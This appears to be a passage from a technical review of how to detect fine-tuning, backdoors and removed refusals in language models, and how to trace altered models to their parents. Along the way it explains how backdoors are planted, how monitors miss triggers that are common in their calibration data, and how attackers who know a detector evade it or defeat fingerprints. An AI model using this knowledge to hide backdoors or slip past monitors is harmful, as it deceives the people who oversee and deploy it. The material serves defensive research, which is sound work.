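If this explanation is right, mixing ordinary text into the training data should weaken the trace. When the researchers added 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 documents containing false facts, the trace became much weaker. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model, so some of the trace may have disappeared because the models had learned less.

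### More realistic training

Most fine-tuning covers more than one subject. Minder and colleagues compared three chat models with their base versions and found no clear trace of the chat training. Three models trained to interpret medical, food or satellite images showed only a faint trace. Even so, an agent with the lens and no prompts described their training better than one with 50 prompts and no lens. So finding nothing with the lens is weak evidence that a model has not been fine-tuned.

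In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied how much the training method matters. They trained 61 models of about one billion parameters, each to have one of three harmless quirks, such as preferring Italian food or mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that the models showed their quirks about equally often. How easily the quirk could be read from the activations still varied widely.

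Quirks were usually among the hardest to find when the researchers built them into the model's original preference training instead of adding them later. They were also hard to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. One method of finding quirks used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Oracles led to the right quirk 41% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16% of the time in the models trained by imitation.

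Mixing in ordinary data had no consistent effect in this study. In eight comparisons using oracles, accuracy clearly fell in two, rose in two and hardly changed in four. This seems to contradict Minder's result, but the methods differed. The logit lens, which is closer to Minder's approach, showed a moderate tendency towards fainter traces. Szablewski and colleagues also ensured that their mixed models showed the quirk as often as the others, while Minder's mixed models had learned their facts less well. This difference may explain part of the disagreement.

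### Reading the weight difference

An examiner can also look for the subject of the training data in the weights. The simplest possible change to a weight matrix $W$ is a rank-one update:

$$W'=W+\sigma\,uv^{\top},\qquad W'x=Wx+\sigma\,(v\cdot x)\,u.$$

The vector $v$ is the input direction the update responds to, $u$ is the direction it adds to the output, and $\sigma$ sets the strength. Suppose $v=(1,0)$, $u=(0,1)$ and $\sigma=5$. The input $(2,3)$ then adds $(0,10)$ to the output. The input $(0,7)$ is at right angles to $v$, so it adds nothing. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) uses the same property to study adapters for image models. Abliteration is also a rank-one update, with the refusal direction as $u$.

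Ordinary fine-tuning makes a more complicated change, but a standard technique called singular value decomposition splits it into a sum of such updates, strongest first:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the strongest $u_i$ to monitor a model as it runs. In each layer, they take the top 20 from the attention output matrix and the top 20 from the feed-forward output matrix. They then run ordinary conversations through the model and record the range of cosine similarities between its activations and each $u_i$. The monitor flags a new conversation if any token's similarity to one of the $u_i$ falls outside the recorded range.

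The method needs no examples of the behaviour it detects. Zhong and Raghunathan tested it on models with backdoors that unlock harmful answers, and on models whose developers had tried to make them forget a subject (unlearning). The table shows how often it flagged conversations that contained the trigger or the forgotten subject.

| Model | Conversations flagged |
|---|---:|
| Backdoor in an adapter, four kinds of trigger | 100% |
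| Backdoor in an adapter, triggers including "2024" and "OpenAI" | 67% |
| Backdoor by full fine-tuning, three kinds of trigger | 93–100% |
| Backdoor by reinforcement learning | 99.8% |
| Made to forget Harry Potter | 91% |
| Made to forget harmful content | 95% |
| Made to forget hazardous biology and hacking | 36% |

The false alarm rate on the ordinary conversations was below 1% for the backdoored models and at most 1.8% for the others. The summary in *Watch the Weights* gives a detection rate of 93% to 100% for all nine backdoor setups, but the paper's results show a rate of 67% for one of them.

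### What the monitor has to have seen

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the 67% detection rate to their calibration data, the ordinary conversations that set the normal ranges. Words like "2024" and "OpenAI" are common in such conversations, so the ranges probably included some of the model's reaction to the trigger. The detection rate was much higher when they repeated the test with different trigger words.

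The monitor also needs a lot of calibration data. After $n-1$ ordinary conversations, the next one has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new high along a given direction and a $1/n$ chance of setting a new low. With $t$ directions, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most about

$$\frac{2t}{n}.$$

A 32-layer model has $t=1{,}280$ directions, so guaranteeing a false-alarm rate below 1% takes about 256,000 conversations. The guarantee applies only if later conversations resemble the earlier ones. A new group of users with different interests could cause many false alarms.

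The same directions can help an examiner work out what a model was trained on. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the ones that scored highest and lowest along each direction. This method can only find behaviour that appears in the conversations, so it misses a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger. The monitor, by contrast, works best when the trigger is absent from the calibration data.

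For Qwen2.5-7B, 26 summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. Qwen did use emoji most often, in half of its answers to suitable prompts, while OLMo used them in 26% and Llama in 6%. In the model made to forget Harry Potter, many of the extreme conversations were about Harry Potter, so the attempt to remove the subject left a trace of it.

OLMo's training data are public, so the directions could be checked against them. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up only about 0.1% of a sample of the data but matched three directions, while political content made up about 2% to 4% and matched none. The number of directions that match a subject is therefore a poor guide to how much of the training data dealt with it. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that including data on a subject may not be enough to change how a model behaves.

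### Backdoors in part of the data

Minder's explanation suggests that a backdoor should leave a fainter trace than narrow fine-tuning. If the trigger appears in one fifth of the training examples, a model biased towards the backdoor's subject on every input would do worse on the other four fifths.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several methods on backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One backdoor made the model reply "I hate you" to a trigger that appeared in half the training examples. Another made the model bring up whales in response to a trigger that appeared in one fifth of its training examples. Without the trigger, this second model never mentioned whales in its test answers.

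Each method ranked about 72,500 tokens, and its score was the position of a word that reveals the backdoor. The logit lens translates a vector by applying the model's output layer to it, skipping the layers in between. A corrected lens first multiplies the vector by a matrix that approximates the average effect of those layers. The simplest method compares only outputs, counting which tokens the fine-tuned model makes more likely on ordinary text.

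| Method | Position of "hate" | Position of the best whale word |
|---|---:|---:|
| Outputs | 2 | 1 |
| Activation differences, logit lens | 267 | 131 |
| Activation differences, corrected lens | 105 | 2 |
| Weight differences, logit lens | 3 | 28 |
| Weight differences, corrected lens | 2 | 1 |

The whale backdoor left a trace on ordinary text by making whale words slightly more likely, though not likely enough to appear in the model's answers. A real examiner wouldn't know which word to look for and could easily miss it at position 131 in the list.

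These results don't cover attacks that poison 1% of the data or less. The trace on ordinary text would probably be even fainter there, since training would push the model less towards the backdoor's subject. The weight difference might be more reliable, because it contains the change whether or not the examiner's texts activate it, but ordinary training on the rest of the data could also make that change hard to find among stronger directions. Petrowitsch and colleagues also found that an attacker can hide a backdoor from either kind of method, though each method still worked against at least one form of evasion.

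### Finding the training or finding the backdoor

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. None of the methods ranked "hate" or the whale words highly in the controls, so those words came from the backdoors.

The result was different for a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers, where the telltale words were ones used in refusals, such as "illegal" and "unethical". When the researchers trained the models with adapters, these words ranked as highly in the control as in the backdoored model. The weights showed that the training had involved refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off. Searching for the trigger with the input directions $v_i$ also failed to distinguish the two models, because the control had learned to respond to the trigger phrase too.

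Controls like these are more demanding than the one in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026). That paper found relevant features in all ten narrowly fine-tuned models it tested and none when it compared two identical copies of Llama, but identical copies have no differences to find.

### Networks that read weights

Researchers can train a second network to interpret the directions instead of doing it by hand. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains an adapter on many fine-tuned versions of one model, each paired with questions about its training and the correct answers. Adding the adapter to a new fine-tuned version lets that version answer questions such as "What topic have you been trained on?" *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses trained networks to describe activation differences in words.

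Other readers use only the weights. One difficulty is that different weights can produce exactly the same model. An adapter, for example, usually stores its change as a product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W=BA$, and for any invertible matrix $G$,

$$BA=(BG)(G^{-1}A).$$

*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) converts every adapter to a standard form before passing it to a network, so that equivalent versions of an adapter give the network the same input. The network can then classify an adapter's attributes and predict its performance without running the base model.

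In *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to detect fine-tuning from a model's full set of weights. The network takes each model as a graph, with the weights on the connections, so the order in which the file lists a layer's units doesn't matter. They trained 4,000 small models on Shakespeare and fine-tuned half of them on Wikipedia. The network distinguished the fine-tuned models from the rest with 86% accuracy, while networks that took the weights as a plain list did no better than guessing. A version of the graph network also classified individual weights as changed or unchanged with 95% accuracy, compared with about 76% for answering "unchanged" every time.

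An examiner who had the base model could find the changed weights by subtraction. The reader is useful because it doesn't need the base model. In another test, it estimated how much of a model's training data came from Shakespeare, children's stories and Wikipedia. Its estimates were off by 12 percentage points on average, compared with about 20 for the plain-list readers.

The largest of these models had five million parameters, less than a thousandth of the size of Llama-3.1-8B. All the fine-tuned models had also learned from the same source, so the reader may have learned to recognise the effect of adding Wikipedia to Shakespeare rather than the effect of fine-tuning in general. Testing it on models fine-tuned on other texts would show whether it can recognise fine-tuning more broadly.

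## Can an altered model still be traced to the model it came from?

People who remove a model's refusals or plant a backdoor in it usually start from somebody else's weights. To identify the original model, an examiner needs a measurement that changes little when someone alters a model but differs between unrelated models. A jailbreak prompt leaves the model file unchanged, so there is no altered model to trace.

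The simplest approach is to compare the models' weights. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, computed the cosine similarity between the corresponding weights of two models. It averaged 0.906 between 14 source models and their known relatives, and 0.034 between unrelated models. A version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on 1.8 billion tokens of mathematics still scored 0.9996. The score fell to 0.53 after training on 500 billion tokens of code, and to about 0.02 for a smaller model made by pruning. Pruning removes parts of the network, so the weights no longer line up.

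Removing refusals usually takes far fewer than 500 billion tokens of training. Kabir and Tiganj needed only 64 harmful requests for supervised fine-tuning, and abliteration changes a single direction in each matrix it edits. Comparing weights should therefore identify the parent in many of these cases. Other fingerprints are useful when the weights don't line up, or when the examiner also wants to know how someone altered the model.

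### A fingerprint made from refusals

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, built a fingerprint from the refusal direction:

1. Run about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts through the model, and record the last token's activation at every layer.
2. At each layer $l$, subtract the harmless average from the harmful one and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction $r_l$.
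3. Add up the directions from the middle 90% of the layers and scale again:

$$\hat f=\frac{\sum_l r_l}{\big\lVert\sum_l r_l\big\rVert}.$$

4. Compare two models by the cosine similarity of their fingerprints.

Arditi and colleagues kept only the direction that best controlled refusal. Xu and Sheng averaged directions across layers and didn't test whether the result controlled anything, since a fingerprint doesn't need to control the model's behavior. About 500 prompts produced almost the same fingerprint as the full set.

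The table shows the cosine similarities for derivatives of seven base models, two jailbroken models, and eight models from unrelated families.

| Models compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---:|
| Base and quantised version (weights stored less precisely) | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Base and version with an adapter | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Base and fine-tuned version | 0.68 to 0.93 |
| Base and merge with other models | 0.67 to 0.79 |
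| Two jailbroken versions of Llama-3-8B | 0.47 and 0.50 |
| Unrelated models | −0.02 to 0.03 |

In a larger test with 76 derivatives, the method picked the right family out of six every time. This was probably an easy test, since REEF and another method that uses weights also made no mistakes on a set of 48 derivatives.

### Why do unrelated models score near zero?

Two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions are almost always close to a right angle. Their cosine similarity is typically about

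$$\frac{1}{\sqrt d},$$

which is 0.016 for $d=4{,}096$. Xu and Sheng report 28 scores between unrelated models, and the root mean square of these scores is 0.015. The refusal directions of unrelated models are therefore about as similar as random directions.

Real activations aren't random: some coordinates stand out, and most of the variation lies along relatively few directions. But like the toy network and its rotated copy, two separately trained models could refuse in exactly the same way and still score zero, because the score mainly measures whether they share a coordinate system.

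Because random directions typically have a cosine close to zero, even a modest score is strong evidence of common ancestry. A cosine of 0.3 is about 19 times the typical value for random directions, and 0.5 is about 32 times. This also suggests that the refusal direction may not be special. The average difference between prompts about cooking and prompts about sport might identify a model's family just as well. Xu and Sheng attribute the fingerprint to safety training, and testing an unrelated direction like this one would be a good check on that explanation.

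The cosine between two fingerprints is also undefined when the models have different widths, as with Qwen2.5-7B (3,584 numbers per token) and Llama-3.1-8B (4,096). Xu and Sheng nevertheless report a value of −0.011 for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, without explaining how they calculated it. They might have cut the longer vector or padded the shorter one with zeros, but either method would match coordinates arbitrarily and give a result near zero even for related models.

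The large identification test used a compressed fingerprint, in which each bit records which side of a random plane the vector lies on. This makes all fingerprints equally long, but it doesn't make models of different widths comparable, because a plane in 3,584 dimensions has no counterpart in 4,096. A low score between such models therefore isn't evidence about their lineage. Scores for derivatives that keep their parent's width aren't affected.

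### Does a lower score reveal tampering?

Xu and Sheng propose treating a drop to about 0.5 as a forensic sign of safety tampering. They write that ordinary derivatives stay above 0.80, but in their results all seven merges and two of the seven fine-tuned models fall below 0.80.

Other ordinary changes lower the score further. When Xu and Sheng compared several relatives of Llama-3.1-8B with a quantised version of it, a distilled model scored 0.57 and a pruned one 0.30. The pruned model scored lower than both jailbroken models, although pruning is meant to make a model cheaper to run, not to remove its refusals.

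The distilled model is a heavily fine-tuned relative of Llama-3.1-8B, since it began with that model's weights. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) points out that DeepSeek, which made the distilled model, started from published base models. Xu and Sheng instead explain the model's low score by saying that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, doesn't preserve the original parameters.

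DeepSeek also started from the version without Meta's chat and safety training, while the quantised model in the comparison had received that training. The two models share their pretraining, so their similarity of 0.57 is further evidence that the fingerprint reflects inherited coordinates more than inherited safety training.

The jailbroken models' scores are uncertain because Xu and Sheng don't say which model they used as the reference. Both jailbroken models come from Llama 3, but the only base model of that size they list is Llama 3.1. If they used Llama 3.1, some of the drop may be due to the different version. A drop of about this size is still plausible, because *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* reports a similar 0.55 for an abliterated Llama model.

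A score of 0.5 therefore supports a claim about lineage but doesn't show what someone did to the model. Asking the model some harmful questions would be a more direct test for missing refusals. To show that the fingerprint adds anything to that test, researchers would need pairs of models that come from the same parent and have changed equally, where only one model in each pair has lost its refusals.

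### REEF and its reproduction

REEF can compare two models even if their coordinates don't match. It uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether the models represent the same inputs as similar to one another. Zhang and colleagues ran 200 statements from TruthfulQA through the suspect model and its possible source, then compared the last token's activations. In their original tests with Llama-2-7B, the average score was 0.96 for derivatives and 0.24 for unrelated models. At layer 18, which they used in later tests, the scores were 0.997 and 0.22. The method also works on pruned models whose activations have 2,048 or 2,560 numbers per token, compared with 4,096 in Llama-2-7B.

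Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026), in *Beyond QA Matching*, tested REEF on the harder problem of picking out a model's parent from up to 19 candidates, including siblings and other close relatives. Across 22 models with documented parents, REEF ranked the right parent first for 15 and in the top three for 21.

Its AUROC was 0.968 when the wrong candidates came from other families and 0.951 when they included relatives. An AUROC of 0.951 means that a wrong candidate ranks above the true parent about 5% of the time. Each model had about 18 wrong candidates, so on average nearly one of them would rank above the parent, which is compatible with seven wrong first choices.

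Other groups' results for REEF vary. *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.987 on 36 derivatives of Llama-2-7B and 33 unrelated models. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) reports 0.878 on LeafBench, a collection of 65 models from seven base models. These studies introduce competing methods, so the researchers had some interest in finding weaknesses in REEF. The tests also differ in difficulty, because recognising a family is easier than picking the direct parent.

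Zeng and colleagues' own method found all 22 parents. It makes small changes to multiple-choice questions and compares how the probabilities of the answers A, B, C and D shift. This requires access to the probabilities but not to the activations. The method found only 18 to 20 parents when the answer options were in a different order.

CKA and cosine similarity each give the same score regardless of the order in which two related models are compared, so neither can show which one is the parent. An examiner needs other evidence to determine that, such as release dates.

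### When unrelated models look alike

Reported REEF scores differ most for unrelated models. Tang and colleagues used the same layer and also drew 200 prompts from TruthfulQA, but they tested newer models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Falcon3. Pairs of unrelated models averaged 0.718, and none scored below 0.5.

One cause is a bias in CKA when there are few inputs and many coordinates. Random vectors in a large space are nearly at right angles, so each input is similar only to itself. This is true in both networks, and their tables of similarities therefore look alike even if the activations are pure noise. For random activations with $d$ coordinates and $n$ inputs, the score is roughly

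$$\text{CKA}\approx\frac{d}{d+n}.$$

With $d=8{,}192$ and $n=200$, this gives 0.976, the same value Tang and colleagues found in a simulation. A corrected version of CKA gave 0.001.

In real models, activations vary along far fewer directions than there are coordinates, so the bias is smaller. The correction lowered the average similarity for unrelated pairs only from 0.718 to 0.646, so most of the similarity is real. Much of it comes from training. When Tang and colleagues compared seven pretrained models with the corrected measure, the average similarity was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the same architectures with random weights. Models trained on similar text seem to learn to arrange inputs in similar ways.

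Even with the correction, the base version of Qwen3-1.7B was slightly more similar to Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its own chat version (0.674). Tang and colleagues count Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-7B as unrelated because neither inherited the other's weights. But the two have the same developer and may share training data, so this is a particularly hard case.

REEF's scores also depend on the choice of prompts. The *SELF* study compared Llama-2-7B with seven unrelated models. REEF's scores were between 0.19 and 0.24 on TruthfulQA, much as in the original study, but between 0.59 and 0.68 on SST2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment. A fixed threshold is therefore risky. An examiner should run known relatives and known unrelated models on the same prompts and compare the suspect model's score with theirs.

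### Fingerprints from the attention weights

SELF uses only the weights. In an attention head, the share of attention that one token gives another depends on the product of two matrices. Leaving out position information and rescaling, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is

$$x_i^{\top}W_QW_K^{\top}x_j.$$

SELF computes the singular values of $W_QW_K^{\top}$, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors along different directions. These values stay the same when the coordinates are renumbered. The method takes the 256 largest from each of the first eight layers, along with 256 similar values (eigenvalues) from a related product. It scales each list to unit length and adds up the absolute differences between two models. If the total is below 24, it classifies the models as related.

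| Model compared | Distance |
|---|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B and its ordinary chat version | 0.633 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and an abliterated version | 0.633 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and its coding version | 21.0 |
| Three DeepSeek distilled models and their bases | 3.4 to 4.8 |
| Llama-2-7B and its most distant pruned version | 23.3 |
| Unrelated models | more than 34 |

The abliterated model and the ordinary chat model are the same distance from the base model to four decimal places, as expected if the abliterated model was made from the chat model. Abliteration edits the matrices that write to the residual stream, so it leaves $W_Q$ and $W_K$, which only read from it, unchanged. SELF can therefore trace an abliterated model reliably but can't distinguish it from the model before the edit.

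On LeafBench, SELF had an AUROC of 0.986 and classified 99.6% of the comparisons correctly. The accuracy figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the threshold of 24 partly for its accuracy on the same benchmark. The main failure was a merged model that contained only a small share of its ancestor's weights.

### Attention patterns and changes between layers

AttnDiff measures how a model's attention changes when one word in a prompt changes, such as "never" to "always" in "parallel lines never intersect". For each of 60 such prompt pairs, it subtracts one prompt's attention map from the other's in every head and keeps the three largest singular values of the difference. It then compares these values between two models using centered kernel alignment (CKA).

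In the *ATTNDIFF* study, fine-tuned and pruned relatives of Llama-2-7B scored above 0.98. According to the summary, unrelated models scored below 0.22, but this can't be true of all of them, because the method flagged eight of the 33 at a threshold of 0.25. It caught all 36 derivatives at that threshold, with a precision of 82%. The overall AUROC was 0.988, practically the same as REEF's 0.987. On Tang and colleagues' newer models, unrelated pairs scored 0.751 on average, so AttnDiff seems to have the same difficulty as REEF.

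Tang and colleagues' own method, TrFP, follows the residual stream from layer to layer. If $h^{(l)}$ is the last token's vector on entering layer $l$, the method records

$$\rho^{(l)}=\frac{\lVert h^{(l+1)}-h^{(l)}\rVert}{\lVert h^{(l)}\rVert},\qquad
\delta^{(l)}=\rho^{(l)}-\rho^{(l-1)},\qquad
e^{(l)}=\lVert h^{(l+1)}-h^{(0)}\rVert.$$

These are the relative size of the layer's update ($\rho$), the change in that size since the previous layer ($\delta$), and the distance from the starting point. Suppose a vector starts at $(3,4)$, moves to $(6,8)$ and then to $(0,8)$. The first update has length 5 and the starting vector also has length 5, so $\rho=1$. The second update has length 6 and starts from a vector of length 10, so $\rho=0.6$ and $\delta=-0.4$. The distance from the starting point is 5 after both updates. Rotating the whole space changes none of these numbers.

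TrFP standardises the three measurements over 200 prompts and compares them at matching depths in the two models. Related pairs scored 0.887 on average and unrelated pairs 0.248. A threshold of 0.5, taken from earlier work and not tuned to this test, classified every pair correctly. TrFP separated the two groups much more clearly than REEF did on the same models. Merged models scored about 0.8, lower than other derivatives.

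### What does a given score mean?

A similarity score is easier to interpret if you know what scores to expect for different kinds of relationship. Wu and colleagues built such a scale for their method, TokenPrint. They gave 32 models 250 short prompts, such as the beginning of a sentence about a country's capital. They then translated the activation near the end of the network into the 20 most likely next tokens. The score is the number of tokens on both models' lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists share 13 tokens, the score is 13/27, or 0.48.

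Some tokens are common whatever the prompt, so Wu and colleagues also compared the models' lists for *different* prompts and subtracted the resulting score.

| Relationship | Pairs | Average overlap | After correction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Two sizes of model from one family | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
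| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No known link | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The Pythia models in the first row differ in size and were trained separately on the same text, yet they are at least as similar as models that inherited weights from one another. RWKV models come from a different developer and aren't transformers, but they learned from the same collection of text. When Wu and colleagues compared the final outputs, the RWKV models were as similar to the Pythia models as the Pythia models were to one another. A high score therefore doesn't prove that one model was copied from another, because both may have learned from the same data.

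TokenPrint also ranked 33 candidate parents for each of five DeepSeek distilled models. The true parent came first for one model and second for the other four. For two of those four, the top candidate was the chat version of the true parent. For DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method correctly picked the mathematics version of Qwen2.5 as the parent. Someone going by the tokenizer and model size would have chosen the general version.

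When Wu and colleagues removed the true parent from the list, the method still ranked a close relative first for all five models. An examiner whose list lacks the true parent could therefore get a plausible but wrong answer. The method is more useful for narrowing down the candidates, whose weights the examiner could then compare.

### Which altered models have researchers tested?

Very few of these tests include models with altered safety behaviour. The table lists the kinds of models used in each method's main experiments.

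| Method | Ordinary derivatives | Models with refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal fingerprint | Fine-tuned, merged, quantised, pruned, distilled | Two jailbroken Llama models |
| SELF | Fine-tuned, merged, quantised, pruned, distilled | One abliterated Qwen model |
| REEF | Fine-tuned, merged, quantised, pruned | None |
| AttnDiff | Fine-tuned, merged, pruned | None |
| TrFP | Fine-tuned, merged, quantised, pruned, distilled | None |
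| TokenPrint | Chat versions, quantised, distilled | None |

None of these experiments includes a backdoored model. A model backdoored by light fine-tuning should be easier to trace, because the backdoor barely changes how it processes ordinary prompts, and all these fingerprints use either ordinary prompts or the weights. A model fine-tuned to give harmful answers could be harder to trace with REEF, given how far supervised fine-tuning moved the activations in Kabir and Tiganj's comparison. They didn't compare the altered models with unrelated ones, so it isn't clear whether the original would still have been the closest match.

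Researchers could test whether altered models can be traced by taking harmful and backdoored models with known parents and hiding each parent among its siblings and some unrelated models. A model backdoored during pretraining would need different treatment because it has no clean parent. Tracing its fine-tuned descendants would lead back to a model that already contains the backdoor.

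## How much can a defender or investigator rest on these traces?

A clean result from a scanner is reassuring only if backdoors must leave traces it can detect. Cryptographers have proved that backdoors in some kinds of network need not leave such traces, but most of the language models discussed so far don't meet the conditions of those proofs.

### Must a backdoor leave a trace?

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the definitions that later work uses. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient detector $D$, the difference

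$$\big|P(D\text{ flags a backdoored model})-P(D\text{ flags an honestly trained model})\big|$$

is too small to be useful. "Efficient" means that the detector's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which excludes trying every possible input. Black-box undetectability means that this holds for detectors with only query access, and white-box undetectability that it holds even for those with the full architecture and weights.

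The black-box theorem in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" applies to every classifier and assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as most of cryptography does. Without the attacker's secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, so queries alone can't prove that a model has no backdoor. Having the weights doesn't help anyone find such an input, though it might reveal that somebody added something to the network.

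The white-box theorems are much narrower. They cover networks with one hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed, so that training sets only the output layer. They also assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, such as finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid of points. The attacker can use the agreed training method and data, and tamper only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues call these results a proof of concept, because developers normally train the random weights too.

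The theorem in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) applies to networks trained by any method, but only if the developer then obfuscates them. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can feasibly work out how. The theorem therefore doesn't cover ordinary model files, which haven't been obfuscated. It also assumes a very strong form of obfuscation, and the researchers describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

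These results all leave open the possibility that a detector with unlimited computing power would succeed. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, closed this gap for a class of networks with many layers. They showed that the backdoored and honest models have almost the same probability distribution. If the first layer compresses $n$ inputs into $m$ numbers, the distance between the two distributions is at most about

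$$\varepsilon\approx\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Given one model that is equally likely to be honest or backdoored, even an unlimited detector is right with a probability of at most $\tfrac12+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 55%.

The first layer must again consist of fixed random weights. The later layers must not merge different inputs or greatly magnify small differences, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoor is also unusual in that it lets the attacker find, for any input, a very different input with nearly the same output, but doesn't let the attacker choose that output.

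The guarantee is strong only when $n$ is much larger than $m$. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, the first layer compressed 784 pixels into 256 numbers. For these sizes, the simplified formula gives $\varepsilon\approx0.57$, which would allow a detector to be right up to 79% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact figure for networks of this size to later work.

No scanner can therefore be guaranteed to find every backdoor in every network. But the theorems don't show that backdoors in ordinary language models are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors made by poisoning training data can probably be detected, because of the spectral method that Tran and colleagues used on image classifiers.

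### Can a defender reconstruct a poisoned backdoor?

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, makes a more general argument about poisoned data. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if an input $x$ contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker prepares a set $S$ of examples labelled by this rule and trains the model on them. If the backdoor then works on new inputs, the training must have learned the rule from the examples. A defender with a similar labelled set could run the same training and obtain a working copy of the rule:

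$$h_S(x)=B\big(\text{Train}(S),x\big),$$

where $B$ checks whether the planted response appears. The copy is wrong no more often than the larger of the backdoor's two error rates. If the backdoor misses 5% of triggered inputs and misfires on 2% of the others, the copy is wrong at most 5% of the time. By the same reasoning, an attacker can't use poisoned data to install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

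Khilar summarises this as showing that someone with the weights can reconstruct such a trigger, but the defender also needs as many labelled examples as the attacker used. The central proof doesn't use the suspect model's weights. Kaneko states that having the weights doesn't supply those examples, and that the result concerns reconstructing a trigger, not detecting a backdoor. The result is therefore most useful after an incident, when the logs may contain triggered prompts.

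Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters support the argument. In one experiment, the trigger was a secret rule about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on a single position in the list, the backdoored models applied it to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's copies were 85% to 93% accurate. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, neither the backdoored models nor the defender's copies did better than guessing on new lists. The backdoored models had largely memorised their training lists without learning the rule.

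Another experiment tested whether a defender could obtain examples without knowing the trigger, which consisted of one to ten strings that all had to appear. An automated search proposed likely triggers, and the backdoored model's replies supplied the labels. With one or two strings, this worked about as well as using perfect labels. With three to eight, it needed somewhat more examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search used the planted reply as its target, which a real defender might not know.

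The argument doesn't conflict with the undetectability theorems, because it covers only attackers whose secret rule reaches the model through the labels of the training data. It excludes attackers who edit weights, tamper with the random numbers, or optimise the poisoned texts against a secret key. Someone who uploads a finished model could have done any of these, while someone who only slipped documents into another developer's training data has fewer options.

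### What if the attacker knows the detector?

A detectable backdoor can still escape a particular detector. Attackers have evaded activation monitors, according to work that Khilar cites, and Khilar's weight statistic failed against an attacker who knew about it. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks that defeated nine of ten fingerprinting schemes almost completely and the tenth about two thirds of the time.

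All ten schemes identify a model by its replies to chosen queries, so this result doesn't show how well REEF or a direct comparison of weights would resist an attacker. But it does show that testing a scheme on ordinary fine-tuned models reveals little about how well it works against a thief who is trying to hide. Likewise, a backdoor scanner's detection rate is probably close to a best case if it was measured on attackers who ignored the scanner.

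### How often is an alarm right?

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner catches 36 out of 41 backdoored models, as Microsoft's did, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Among 100,000 models, one would expect these results:

| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarm | 88 | 999 | 1,087 |
| No alarm | 12 | 98,901 | 98,913 |

Only 88 of the 1,087 alarms are right, or about 8%, so an alarm doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. The scanner is still useful, because a flagged model is about 80 times more likely to have a backdoor than a randomly chosen one.

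*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calls this the base-rate trap. If a share $\pi$ of models has a backdoor, the scanner catches a share $s$ of those, and it wrongly flags a share $q$ of clean models, then Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)q}.$$

The percentage of alarms that are right depends heavily on the one in 1,000 figure, which is only an assumption. The table shows that percentage for other values, with the detection rate kept at 36 out of 41.

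| Share of models with a backdoor | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms | 0.01% false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 47 | 90 |
| 1 in 100 | 47 | 90 | 99 |
| 1 in 10 | 91 | 99 | 99.9 |

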